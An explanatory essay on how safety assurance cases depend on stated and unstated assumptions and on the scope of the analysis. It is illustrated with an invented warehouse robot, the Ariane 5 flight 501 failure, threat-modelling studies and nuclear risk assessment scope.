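# Assurance gaps from unstated assumptions and from the scope of a safety analysis

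## How a safety claim depends on assumptions and on a boundary

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers usually call it a safety case when it concerns safety, and there are also security and reliability cases. Assurance cases are used mostly in industries where a failure can kill. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, covers standards from medicine, nuclear power, cars, railways, aviation, oil and gas, and defence. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration among the bodies that promote such cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to the most capable AI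 models.

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes an older approach to assurance, in which investigators studied accidents, authorities issued rules to prevent a repeat, and manufacturers showed that they had followed the rules. The guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, known as DO-178C, still work partly in this way. They set 71 objectives for the most critical programs but do not explicitly explain why meeting them makes an aircraft safe. Rules drawn from past accidents help less with a new kind of machine, so an assurance case adds a written argument for why the evidence is enough for the particular system. Ideally, its author would consider every circumstance the system will meet and everything in it that can fail, but nobody has the resources for that. The author therefore has to assume some conditions and leave some things unexamined.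 The case supports its safety claim only if those assumptions are true, and only for what the author examined.

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement about the system that may be true or false. The evidence is the test reports, analyses and records offered in support. The argument connects the claims to the evidence by breaking the top claim into smaller and smaller claims until each is supported by an item of evidence. A usable claim also has stated limits. The glossary of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's guidance describes a claim as having a property, limits on the property's value, a duration and the conditions under which the claim applies. "The robot is safe" states a property but gives no limits, duration or conditions.

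### An invented robot and its safety case

A hypothetical warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s along aisles where people also work. The safety claim is that it stops before it reaches a person. Its sensor first detects a person 2 m away, and the robot takes 0.3 s to react before it brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m while reacting. Its braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, or 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.0 m. The total is 1.6 m, which leaves 0.4 m to spare.

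Engineers often draw such an argument as a diagram. The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), one of the two widely used notations, originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements for GSN.

| Element | What it holds | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The robot stops before it reaches a person |
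| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | Compare the stopping distance with the detection distance |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | Report of brake tests on a dry floor |
| Context | Information that fixes the meaning or scope of a claim | The analysis covers the robot's own sensor, controller and brakes |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | The floor is dry |
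| Justification | A reason for a choice of claim or strategy | The robot has no way to steer around a person, so stopping is what counts |

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. A "SupportedBy" arrow links a goal to the strategy, sub-goals or evidence that support it. An "InContextOf" arrow attaches a context, an assumption or a justification to a goal or a strategy. No chain of arrows may lead back to its start, since a goal would then support itself. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) uses the same elements for security, with assumption nodes for premises accepted without proof and context nodes for the scope of a claim.

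An assumption attached to a goal applies to the entire argument beneath it, so the author doesn't have to repeat it lower down. (A justification applies only to the element beside it.) This keeps diagrams short, but a large part of the argument can depend on a single assumption, which GSN draws as a small oval. In an example from the standard, a strategy argues that a system is safe because all hazards have been eliminated. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions around the system are bad enough. The oval next to the strategy reads "All credible hazards have been identified". If that assumption is false, the top claim lacks support even if every branch below is flawless.

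The diagram gives people something definite to dispute, but, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group itself points out, drawing it does not settle whether the argument is true. Rushby also complained in 2015 that the exact meaning of assumption and context nodes was not well defined, so two engineers could read the same diagram differently.

### Assumptions, scope and gaps

An assumption is a condition that must be true for a claim to hold, and that the case accepts without support. The GSN standard's wording, an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", fits only assumptions that somebody wrote down. An unstated assumption is one that the argument needs but that appears nowhere in the assurance model. The assurance model is the whole record on which confidence rests, including the claims, arguments, evidence, assumptions and system description.

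An author who divides a claim into parts can easily leave an assumption unstated. Rushby gives the example of an aircraft element that is safe in the air, on the ground, and in transition between them. The conclusion that the element is safe overall follows only if it has no other mode of operation. He also argues that such an assumption differs little, logically, from any other sub-claim, because all of a claim's supports must be true. In practice, an assumption differs from other sub-claims because the argument contains neither evidence for it nor a place where evidence should go.

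The scope, or boundary, of a safety analysis is what it covers: components, people, phases of use, operating conditions and causes of harm. A boundary is part of the idea of a safety case. Under the British Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition, a safety case must argue that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) starts from this definition, and its worked example, a hypothetical insulin pump, shows how much a safety argument depends on such phrases. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, so the argument may no longer apply if a hospital uses it in a way that nobody planned for. Further down, the case divides insulin infusions into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. Some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, and the definitions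 of these two groups may not make clear which one includes an infusion triggered by an attacker.

An assurance gap is a part of a claim, or a condition the claim depends on, that no argument or evidence supports. It is similar to an "assurance deficit", a term Menon, Hawkins and McDermid used in 2009 and which Hawkins and colleagues define as any knowledge gap that rules out total confidence. For example, tests cover only some cases, testers may have run the wrong version of the software, and a word processor may have corrupted the design document. Hawkins and colleagues regard such deficits as inevitable and ask whoever writes the safety case to argue that the remaining ones are tolerable, either because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist or because the rest of the argument depends little on the point.

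A gap means that support is missing, while a deficit may mean only that it is imperfect. Hawkins and colleagues' closest term is "blind spots", areas of an argument for which nobody has presented evidence and where new evidence could support or undermine the argument. The two terms also differ in how they relate to knowledge, since a gap can exist even when someone knows the relevant fact. For example, a warehouse manager may know that the floor is wet every morning, but if the robot's safety case assumes a dry floor, the claim still has a gap.

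### From a model to the real system

The robot's 1.6 m is, strictly, a result about an equation. To say anything about a machine on a warehouse floor it needs a further step, and Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put that step into symbols. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on physical surroundings, and the formula frames their survey of the assumptions in 104 papers:

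(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". On the left, m is a model from a set M of possible models, and x is the material that engineers gathered before the system went into use, such as training data or calibration logs, from a set X. For the robot, m is the stopping equation and x is the brake test report. On the right, w is a real system from a set W, and e is a set of conditions it meets in operation, from a set E. Here w is this robot with these tyres, and e is this aisle with its floor and its people. The tuple u = (w, e, m, x) pairs one real situation with the design work behind it.

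Ĝ is the abstract guarantee, a property that can be proved on the model alone, in this example that the computed stopping distance is less than 2 m. G is the operational guarantee, a statement about the world that observation could refute, here that the robot stops before it reaches anyone. The assumption, A, is a statement about u, so it can concern both the model and the world and connect the two. Li and colleagues give the example of assuming no distribution shift, which means that the observations a system makes in use follow the same statistical pattern as the data x that engineers used to train and calibrate its model. When the pattern changes, a statistical guarantee computed from the old data no longer carries over.

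They also require that an assumption can be either true or false. Their survey excludes statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" because nothing could count as a violation.

If A is false, G loses its support but may still be true. The robot may still stop in time, for example, because the aisle happened to be empty. Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee, but the formula also requires that A and the abstract guarantee together be sufficient for G. A must therefore cover every condition on which the step from model to world depends, including those nobody thought of.

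### How the robot's case fails

Suppose a cleaning machine has just wet the floor, and the robot's braking falls to 1 m/s². The robot still travels 0.6 m before it reacts, but it now needs 2.0 m to brake, so its total stopping distance is 2.6 m. It reaches a person standing 2 m away at about 1.1 m/s.

On the wet floor, the stated assumption is false, but nothing else in the robot's safety case is wrong. Logicians call an argument valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's guidance explains the difference with the syllogism about the mortality of Socrates, which stays valid but becomes unsound if Socrates is a cat. The robot's case is likewise valid but unsound on the wet floor. (Most real assurance arguments make their conclusion probable rather than certain, so the terms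 fit them loosely, but the robot's arithmetic is simple enough for them to fit well.) Because the case states the assumption, a reviewer can check it by asking the warehouse about the floor. Hawkins and colleagues list changes to the design, the way people operate the system, the argument and the evidence as ways to treat a deficit. All four are possible here. For example, the robot could have better tyres, or its brakes could be tested on a wet surface.

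Now suppose the floor is dry and the person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s. The robot needs 0.3 s to react and 1.0 s to brake. In those 1.3 s the person covers 1.95 m and the robot covers 1.6 m, so they would need to be 3.55 m apart at the moment of detection, but they are only 2 m apart. They collide after about 0.6 s, with the robot still moving at 1.4 m/s.

The case includes no assumption about how people move, and the comparison of 1.6 m with 2 m treats them as standing still. Every stated assumption is true and the model satisfies Ĝ, but G is false. The implication fails here because A, as the author wrote it, is too weak. A reviewer who checks each stated assumption will find nothing to object to. Such gaps also combine. On the wet floor, the robot takes 2.3 s to stop and the person walks 3.45 m in that time, so the distance they need rises to 6.05 m.

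In real robotics somebody has written this particular assumption down. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, sets a protective separation distance, the shortest permissible distance between a person and a hazardous moving part. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* (2021) gives the formula:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sr and Ss, the two terms in the invented case, are the distances the robot covers while it reacts and while it stops. C allows for how far a person can intrude before being detected, and Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Sh, the missing term, is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops, calculated as the person's speed multiplied by that time. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) reports that the value to use is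 1.6 m/s if nothing monitors the person's speed. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a robot arm that took 0.1 s to react and 0.43 s to stop needed 0.85 m for Sh alone. The invented robot would need 1.6 m/s × 1.3 s = 2.08 m for Sh alone, which is more than its whole detection distance.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) applies the rule in reverse, deriving the highest speed at which the robot may approach from the current distance and the person's speed. For the invented robot on a dry floor, with a person walking at 1.5 m/s and no allowance for measurement error, that speed is about 1.15 m/s. The figure of 1.6 m/s is still an assumption, and anyone who runs will exceed it, but because it is published, people can argue about whether it is right.

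The last failure can happen on a dry floor with the person standing still. The robot detects somebody 2 m away and stops after 1.6 m, as the case claims. Fleet software elsewhere in the building, which assigns jobs to all the robots, registers this one as stalled and sends it a command to move again. If the controller carries out the command, the robot drives into the person 0.4 m in front of it. The brake tests and the arithmetic were correct, but the context element limited the analysis to the robot's own sensor, controller and brakes, so it did not cover the fleet software.

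Calling this another unstated assumption, that only the robot's own controller ever starts the motors, is accurate but understates the work needed to fix it. One additional term is enough to account for the walking person, but the fleet software has its own rules, faults and operators, and somebody has to analyse it before anyone can say what commands it will send and when.

Such boundaries are common and often deliberate. ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023), the standard for driverless industrial trucks, states that it contains no safety requirements for trailers towed behind a truck. A company that tows a trailer therefore needs another source of assurance for it. The company should also recheck the truck itself, which is inside the boundary, because a trailer without brakes adds weight and so lengthens the truck's stopping distance.

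An explicit assumption can keep an excluded part in view by marking a matter that another party is to resolve, an approach that comes from Adelard, a firm that makes software for editing assurance cases. For the robot, the assumption might read "The fleet software never orders a stopped robot to move while a person is in its path". The software's supplier can then confirm this or refuse to. Until the supplier produces evidence for it, the claim that the robot will not hit anyone still has a gap there.

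## How assumptions fail, and why many are never written down

Even if the fleet software's supplier confirms that the software never restarts a robot with a person in its path, that assumption can fail in four ways.

An assumption may have been false from the start. For example, the software may always have had a manual restart button that the person answering for the supplier did not know about. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, found mistakes of this kind in threat modelling, the systematic search for ways to attack a system. Their participants analysed a service that delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. One participant assumed that the service's delivery reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, but the reports show who received or read a document, and an attacker could use them to infer personal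 details or email addresses. A check before the system goes into use can catch such an error.

An assumption can also be true at first and become false when the world changes. A year after the robot enters service, the supplier might release an update that restarts stalled robots automatically, making an assumption in the unchanged safety case false. Van Landuyt and Joosen consider trust in outside companies and the abilities of attackers especially likely to change, since a data leak or a newly discovered vulnerability can make a previously infeasible attack possible. Somebody has to keep checking such conditions while the system is in use.

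Engineers may also apply the assumption to one system when it is true only of another. The supplier may have had an older robot in mind, which stayed still after every stop until a worker pressed a reset button. The fleet software sent that robot restart commands too, but they had no effect. The years of safe operation that seem to support the assumption all come from a robot that the command could not restart.

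Finally, an assumption can be too vague to test, for example that the fleet software "behaves sensibly around people". Such an assumption adds nothing to the argument and can mislead a reviewer into thinking that somebody has dealt with the fleet software. In an example from Van Landuyt and Joosen, an analyst replaces the assumption that there are sufficient countermeasures against spoofing (pretending to be someone else) with the assumption that the system performs authentication, which a tester can check.

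### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of an assumption that had been true of its predecessor, Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the inquiry board that Lions chaired for the European Space Agency and the French space agency, CNES.

An inertial reference system measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 had two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. The main computer used the active system's data to steer the engine nozzles, and it was designed to switch to the standby system if the active one failed. The systems were almost the same as those on Ariane 4, particularly in their software.

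Part of this software aligned the unit before launch, while the rocket stood still at a known position. After lift-off its results had no meaning. The Ariane 4 engineers nevertheless let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that, if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, they could resume it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software. The board presumed that nobody wanted to change software that worked well. On Ariane 5, the alignment function therefore kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

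One of its results, called the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. A larger value causes an error, which programmers can add code to handle. The engineers had looked for operations that could fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because the unit's computer had a maximum workload target of 80%. They reasoned that each of the three was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

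The assumption that the horizontal bias had an adequate margin was true of Ariane 4, because that rocket's path in its first 40 seconds kept the value well below the limit. But the board found no evidence that anybody had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, so apparently nobody had calculated the size of the margin. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at first and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

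The standby unit failed first, 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine. The horizontal bias exceeded the limit, which caused a conversion error, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit failed for the same reason. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed them as flight data and ordered a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred. The nozzles swung to their extreme positions and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel through the air. Aerodynamic forces tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system. The alignment function would have reached its 50-second limit and stopped about ten seconds after the units failed.

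The shutdown rule also depended on the assumption that any fault would be a random hardware fault. If one unit develops such a fault, shutting it down is reasonable, because the other is probably healthy and can take over. Here both units ran the same code, so a design error disabled both. Lions and his colleagues traced the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures.

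The assumption about the horizontal bias was known within the project, where partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected. But the source code contained no direct reference to a justification, and the project had a great deal of other documentation. The board concluded that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". Reviewers can therefore miss an assumption even when it is recorded somewhere.

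The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the units. The supplier tested the hardware rigorously, but nobody tested a unit against the new rocket's countdown and flight path. This could have been done on the ground with a turntable and simulated accelerometer signals, and the board concluded that it would have exposed the fault.

Simulations of the complete flight could also have revealed the problem, but they used software models in place of the two real units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992. One reason was that the units should be considered fully qualified by their own tests. The others were the precision of the simulated signals and the difficulty of simulating faults with real equipment. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid, but it saw a definite risk in assuming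 that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the units for Ariane 5. After the accident, engineers ran the units' software with the actual trajectory data and reproduced the failure.

The board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the software. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the flight as a case study in system engineering, which fits how the work was divided. The supplier worked from a specification that omitted the trajectory, and the people who ran the flight simulations relied on the supplier's tests. The project had data that would have refuted the assumption, but nobody was assigned to compare the two.

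### Assumptions built into methods, tools, simulators and standards

The Ariane partners at least discussed the horizontal bias. Many other assumptions go unwritten because nobody on a project decides to make them. They come with the method, tool, simulator or standard the project uses.

The rule that a unit should shut down after any error is an example from one method, and threat modelling provides another. Analysts often start from a data flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores and the flows of data between them. The notation has little room for showing security measures or which machine runs each process. Van Landuyt and Joosen found that analysts used written assumptions to supply such facts, such as that two data stores have copies on several machines. If an analyst doesn't write down a fact like this, the next reader has to guess it.

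Tools can make this worse. According to Van Landuyt and Joosen, Microsoft's threat modelling tool had a free-text field for assumptions, and their own tool, SPARTA, could not yet record them. Free text is better than nothing, but software cannot easily use it to find which conclusions depend on an assumption that has become false.

An assumption built into a simulator may exist only as program code. If the warehouse robot's developers test it in a simulator where people always stand still, the robot could pass a million runs, and the test report would contain nothing about walking people. Li and colleagues count simulators, risk maps and components already trained by somebody else among the fixed resources on which guarantees depend. They warn that a guarantee may fail when such a resource does not match the place of use, even if the model of the machine's own motion is accurate.

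Standards are the hardest case, because a company may treat compliance as the whole argument. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, examined this problem in ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. Many safety standards for machinery use Safety Integrity Levels. An engineer estimates the risk that a safety function must control, derives a level from it, and selects measures from tables for that level. An auditor can check each resulting document, but no document states the argument that together they show the machine is safe. That argument depends on what the people who wrote the standard assumed at the time.

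One such assumption is that safety functions are fairly simple, like an emergency stop or a light barrier that switches off a machine. This assumption fails for a mobile robot that swerves around people, because the robot has to predict where each person will go and allow for anyone hidden behind an obstacle. Adler and Klaes point out that ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, similarly does not sufficiently address functions that depend on a detailed awareness of the situation. Standards bodies developed ISO/PAS 21448 for those functions. It covers low levels of driving automation, and according to its text, higher levels might need additional measures.

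The standards also leave a gap for software. They set target failure probabilities for safety functions but apply them only to random hardware faults, and they class all software faults as systematic. Their argument therefore depends on the measures against software faults reducing failures far enough, but the standards neither state this claim explicitly nor give a figure for it. The Ariane programme drew a similar line between random hardware failures and all other failures.

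This gap matters more when a safety function uses machine learning. At the strictest level, the target is one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of trained models on common classification tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. A new table of measures for AI would not show that such a model meets the target.

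Adler and Klaes propose that manufacturers turn the implicit argument into an assurance case, using the documents that the standard requires as evidence, so that missing conditions are easier to see. Their example is a component with an infrared camera that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. Its reports are correct only if the camera can detect the worker's body heat through clothing. No other component can guarantee this, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. In a refrigerated warehouse, where people wear thick insulated jackets, such a restriction might make the camera unusable.

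The reasoning is persuasive, but Adler and Klaes support it only with examples and a workshop discussion. They did not measure how many gaps people find when they write out a standard's argument. They also report that auditors lack objective criteria for accepting an assurance case, that few people know both safety engineering and data science, and that a checklist can be faster and cheaper. Reviewers can examine a written argument, but they still need to know enough about the warehouse to think of the jackets.

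### What researchers state about their own systems

The survey by Li and colleagues gives some idea of which assumptions people write down. They selected 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on assurance while a system runs. From these they extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, or about four assumptions per paper.

The researchers used grounded theory, which builds categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. In the first step, open coding, they marked each guarantee, the assumptions behind it and any statement about what would happen if an assumption failed. They looked for the word "assume" and for phrases such as "given" and "provided that". In axial coding, they compared the passages and settled on 14 tags for assumptions. An assumption could have more than one tag. In selective coding, they grouped the tags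 into four categories. Two coders checked a sample of 10–20% for consistency.

| Category | What the assumptions concern | Share of 637 tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the model represents the system, how accurate it is, and properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, people, faults and attacks, and fixed resources such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Motion, actuators, starting conditions and timing | 18.7% |
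| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

The percentages are shares of the 637 tags, not of the 423 assumptions. About 54 tags across the whole survey concern sensing and perception, which is few given that a machine can avoid only what it detects. Perception assumptions also made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for performance or feasibility guarantees. Some papers state their perception assumptions exactly. In one, a safety guarantee holds only if no more than a fixed number of measurements go missing in any period of a given length.

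Assumptions about neural networks are rarer still. In the modelling category, the two tags for how a model represents a system and how accurate it is make up 49.8% of all tags, while the two neural network tags make up about 4%. The assumptions about a network's behaviour mostly concern properties it gets from training, such as a limit on how much its output may change when its input changes slightly. Most papers with a neural component treat it as another mathematical function. If a guarantee in one of these papers fails, a reader can't easily tell whether anyone had examined the network's own properties.

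A count of stated assumptions cannot show how many are missing. A paper may omit sensing because its guarantee does not depend on it, or because its authors took perfect sensing for granted. Li and colleagues suspect that the second reason applies to many analyses, but both kinds of paper add zero to the count. Telling them apart would require working out what each guarantee needs and comparing that with the text.

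The count also gives every assumption equal weight. In the robot's safety case, it would include the assumption that the floor is dry once and omit the assumption that people stand still, which is never written down.

Li and colleagues name several limits of their survey. Their tag for how a model represents a system is broad, and may have included assumptions that belonged under sensing or neural networks. They chose papers with explicit guarantees, which probably favours modelling, and they excluded research on how people interact with such machines. Authors may also omit assumptions because of page limits or writing conventions, so an assumption missing from a paper may still appear in the documents behind a deployed system. The survey is good evidence of what researchers in these fields report, but weaker evidence of what engineers overlook.

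### Assumptions in 96 threat models of one system

Each paper in that survey has its own subject, so differences between papers may come from the system or from the author. Van Landuyt and Joosen removed differences between systems by having 91 master's students and five experts analyse the same one. The participants used STRIDE, a threat modelling method named for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action one has taken), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They considered only the first four types of threat and worked on paper for up to two and a half hours, from the same data flow diagram. Each listed threats and wrote assumptions on a separate sheet.

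The students wrote 602 assumptions and the experts wrote 38. About 59% excluded threats from the analysis. For example, the assumption that encryption keys are stored safely excludes all threats in which an attacker steals a key. Other assumptions explained why a threat was possible or how urgent it was. An assumption that excludes a threat also narrows the scope of the analysis, and if it is false, every threat it excluded applies again.

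Only about 30% of the assumptions stated this effect. The rest gave just a condition, such as "passwords are encrypted", and the researchers had to infer its purpose from the rest of the threat model, which they could not do for 14 assumptions. If a participant later learned that the passwords were not encrypted, the sheet would not show which threats to reconsider. Van Landuyt and Joosen therefore recommend recording both the condition and the threats that it excludes. A GSN diagram provides some of this information, because the position of an assumption shows which claim depends on it, but the diagram need not list the hazards that the author left out because of the assumption.

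Assumptions about attackers and about trust in outside parties were often indirect. They made up 17% of the total, but participants explicitly mentioned the attacker or the trust in only 7% of all assumptions. One participant wrote that employees had training in password management and so had passwords that nobody could guess. That claim relies on an unstated belief about what attackers can do.

In the study, 85% of the students found it difficult to specify their assumptions, even though the researchers had asked for them in writing and almost all the students said they knew the system well enough for the task. Difficulty is therefore part of the reason assumptions stay unwritten, along with haste and inattention. The researchers also found no clear correlation between the number of assumptions and the number of threats a participant identified.

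These results come mostly from students working on one application in a timed session, and the time limit may have encouraged participants to exclude threats. Two experts classified the assumptions by hand and then settled their disagreements. The share of excluding assumptions was higher among the five expert participants, at 74%, but that group is too small for a comparison. Van Landuyt and Joosen also judged 39 of the students' assumptions and one of the experts' to be implausible. They did not try to establish which necessary assumptions the participants had left out, so their study, like the survey, does not measure such omissions.

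### Which assumptions need stating

An engineer who must write down every assumption can object that the list has no end. The robot's safety claim also requires that the roof stays up, that nobody pours oil in the aisle and that no magnet pulls the robot forward. AI researchers call a version of this the qualification problem. The Missionaries and Cannibals puzzle, often used in AI, illustrates it. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person rowing boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The puzzle's text includes nothing about leaks, but any solution depends on the boat staying afloat.

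One reply is that people can reason from an incomplete list of assumptions if they remember that it may be incomplete. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1996) describes a form of reasoning that treats the known facts as the only relevant ones. Its conclusions are conjectures, and a program could act on them at once or first look for further facts that might change its plan. Similarly, someone writing a safety case may stop listing assumptions at some point, as long as everyone accepts that the list's completeness can be challenged.

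A more practical reply is to list only the assumptions that some observation could show to be false and that would change the claim if they were false. Li and colleagues similarly excluded trivial statements such as "all variables are well-defined". In the robot example, the assumption that the floor is dry passes this test, but an assumption about the colour of the shelves fails because the colour has no effect on stopping.

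The test works better when the author states the assumption as a quantity. Water, oil, dust and worn tyres could each be listed separately in the safety case, but they all matter because they reduce braking. The robot travels 0.6 m before it brakes, which leaves 1.4 m to stop, so it must brake at about 1.43 m/s² or more. A single assumption that it can brake at this rate covers all four causes. It also distinguishes a slightly damp floor, which reduces braking but leaves the claim true, from a wet floor, which makes the claim false.

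The Ariane 5 case suggests that the objection is weaker in practice than in theory. The engineers identified seven variables at risk and left only three unprotected. After the accident, Lions and his colleagues recommended identifying all implicit assumptions in the flight software and its justification documents about the values of quantities supplied by the equipment. Software has a finite number of such quantities. They also asked for outside reviewers to examine the substance of the arguments instead of checking that somebody had carried out each verification.

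The test still leaves room for judgement. The assumption that the roof will not collapse passes it, since anyone could observe a collapse and the robot might then hit someone, but few authors would write that assumption down because they consider it almost certain to hold. The Ariane engineers left the horizontal bias unprotected for much the same reason, so an author's confidence is a poor reason to omit an assumption unless evidence supports it. For the roof, that evidence could be a structural inspection, and for the horizontal bias it would have been a calculation with the new trajectory.

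The record of an assumption should help whoever later finds it false. Van Landuyt and Joosen describe a template by Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, with fields for the impact if the assumption is wrong, whom to ask about it and who is following it up. If an author cannot fill in the impact field, then probably either the assumption does not matter or the author has not yet understood why it does.

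All of this helps only with conditions that somebody has already thought of. An author who checked the robot's stopping equation term by term would never find the assumption that people stand still.

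## How the boundary of an analysis leaves hazards out

In the robot's safety case, the author excluded the fleet software by choosing which components to analyse. Other choices also set the boundary of an analysis, and each can exclude a different kind of hazard.

| Choice | Boundary in the robot's case | A hazard outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The robot's sensor, controller and brakes | The fleet software restarts a stopped robot |
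| People | Somebody standing in the aisle | A technician covers the sensor to clear a fault and forgets to uncover it |
| Phases of use | Driving along an aisle | The robot moves while somebody is repairing it |
| Operating conditions | A dry floor and a clean sensor | Dust delays detection |
| Causes | Faults and wear | An intruder sends commands over the wireless network |
| Harm that counts | The robot hits a person | The load slides off when the robot brakes hard |

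Only the first of these boundaries appears in the robot's diagram, as a context element. A reader has to infer the others from the wording of the claim and the choice of tests. Developers of AI models similarly have to choose whether a safety argument covers only the model or also the tools and people around it.

Nuclear engineers write down more of these choices. They use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how often accidents will happen by modelling the combinations of failures that lead to them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) defines the scope of an assessment by the measure of risk, the plant's operating states and the hazards that can disturb the plant.

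The scope of a nuclear plant's risk assessment affects what the result means. A "Level 1" assessment stops at damage to the reactor core, so it gives a frequency of core damage but no figure for harm to people living nearby. A "Level 3" assessment also estimates early deaths and fatal cancers. Operating states include full power, low power and shutdown, but some operators have chosen not to model accidents during shutdown, so their results don't measure how safe the plant is in that state.

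Drouin and colleagues provide a table of hazards with 43 entries, including earthquakes, internal fires, frost, sandstorms and satellite strikes, but none for sabotage or cyber attack. They warn that the list may be incomplete and ask analysts to look for other hazards at each site. The omission probably reflects a division of work, since US regulators deal with nuclear security under separate rules. Even so, a risk estimate based on the table alone leaves out deliberate attacks. An attacker could deliberately cause two unrelated faults at the same moment, even though that combination may be extremely rare when faults occur at random.

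How wide the boundary of an analysis needs to be depends on the decision it supports. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a plant that replaces a component built to withstand earthquakes with one that is not. If the new component is just as reliable in every other situation, the engineers need to reassess only the earthquake risk. If its reliability also differs in other accidents, they have to include those too. Engineers using this method trace what a change affects and then check that the assessment includes all of it, so they can miss effects they don't know about.

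### Evidence for seven of ten operating modes

Menon, Hawkins and McDermid, who introduced the term "assurance deficit", write that the assurance of a claim depends partly on scope, which is how much of the claim the supporting evidence covers. In their example, a claim concerns ten operating modes but the evidence covers only seven, so the claim has no support for the other three.

Suppose the analysis covers the warehouse robot's seven driving modes but leaves out charging, repair and manual recovery after a fault. A project can spend a great deal on more tests, more accurate instruments and independent checks of the driving modes without reducing the gap, because none of this provides evidence about the other three. It would also be wrong to call the claim 70% supported, because the modes need not carry equal risk. The robot might be in the three omitted modes only 1% of the time, but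 during a repair somebody may have a hand inside the machine and may have switched off the sensor.

When an assessment doesn't cover everything a decision needs, Drouin and colleagues allow three responses. The engineers can extend the analysis, change the proposal so that the missing part no longer matters, or show that it contributes little even under pessimistic assumptions. For the robot, the second response could mean claiming safety only for the seven driving modes. That narrower claim has full support, but the repair hazards still exist. Whoever maintains the robot needs to know that its safety case doesn't cover repairs, and needs a separate safety argument for that work.

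### Known omissions and unknown ones

Drouin and colleagues use the term "completeness uncertainty" for the uncertainty that arises when an assessment leaves out risk contributors. They distinguish contributors that analysts know about but have not included from those that nobody has thought of.

Analysts may leave out a known contributor because they have no accepted method for assessing it, as with the effects of ageing or of how a company is organised. They may also lack the resources or believe that the contribution is negligible. For example, they may omit fires started by earthquakes to save effort. In each case, somebody can at least ask how bad the omitted contributor could be.

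A bounding analysis answers that question with a deliberately pessimistic estimate. Suppose the robot's safety analysis has left out dust on the sensor, and tests then show that dust never adds more than 0.15 s to the reaction time. The robot would travel 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 m before braking and 1.0 m while braking. The total of 1.9 m is still less than 2 m, so the safety analysis can leave dust out of its detailed model and cite this calculation as the reason. The same approach fails for the fleet software, because in the worst case the software restarts the robot with a person directly in front of it, which makes the claim false.

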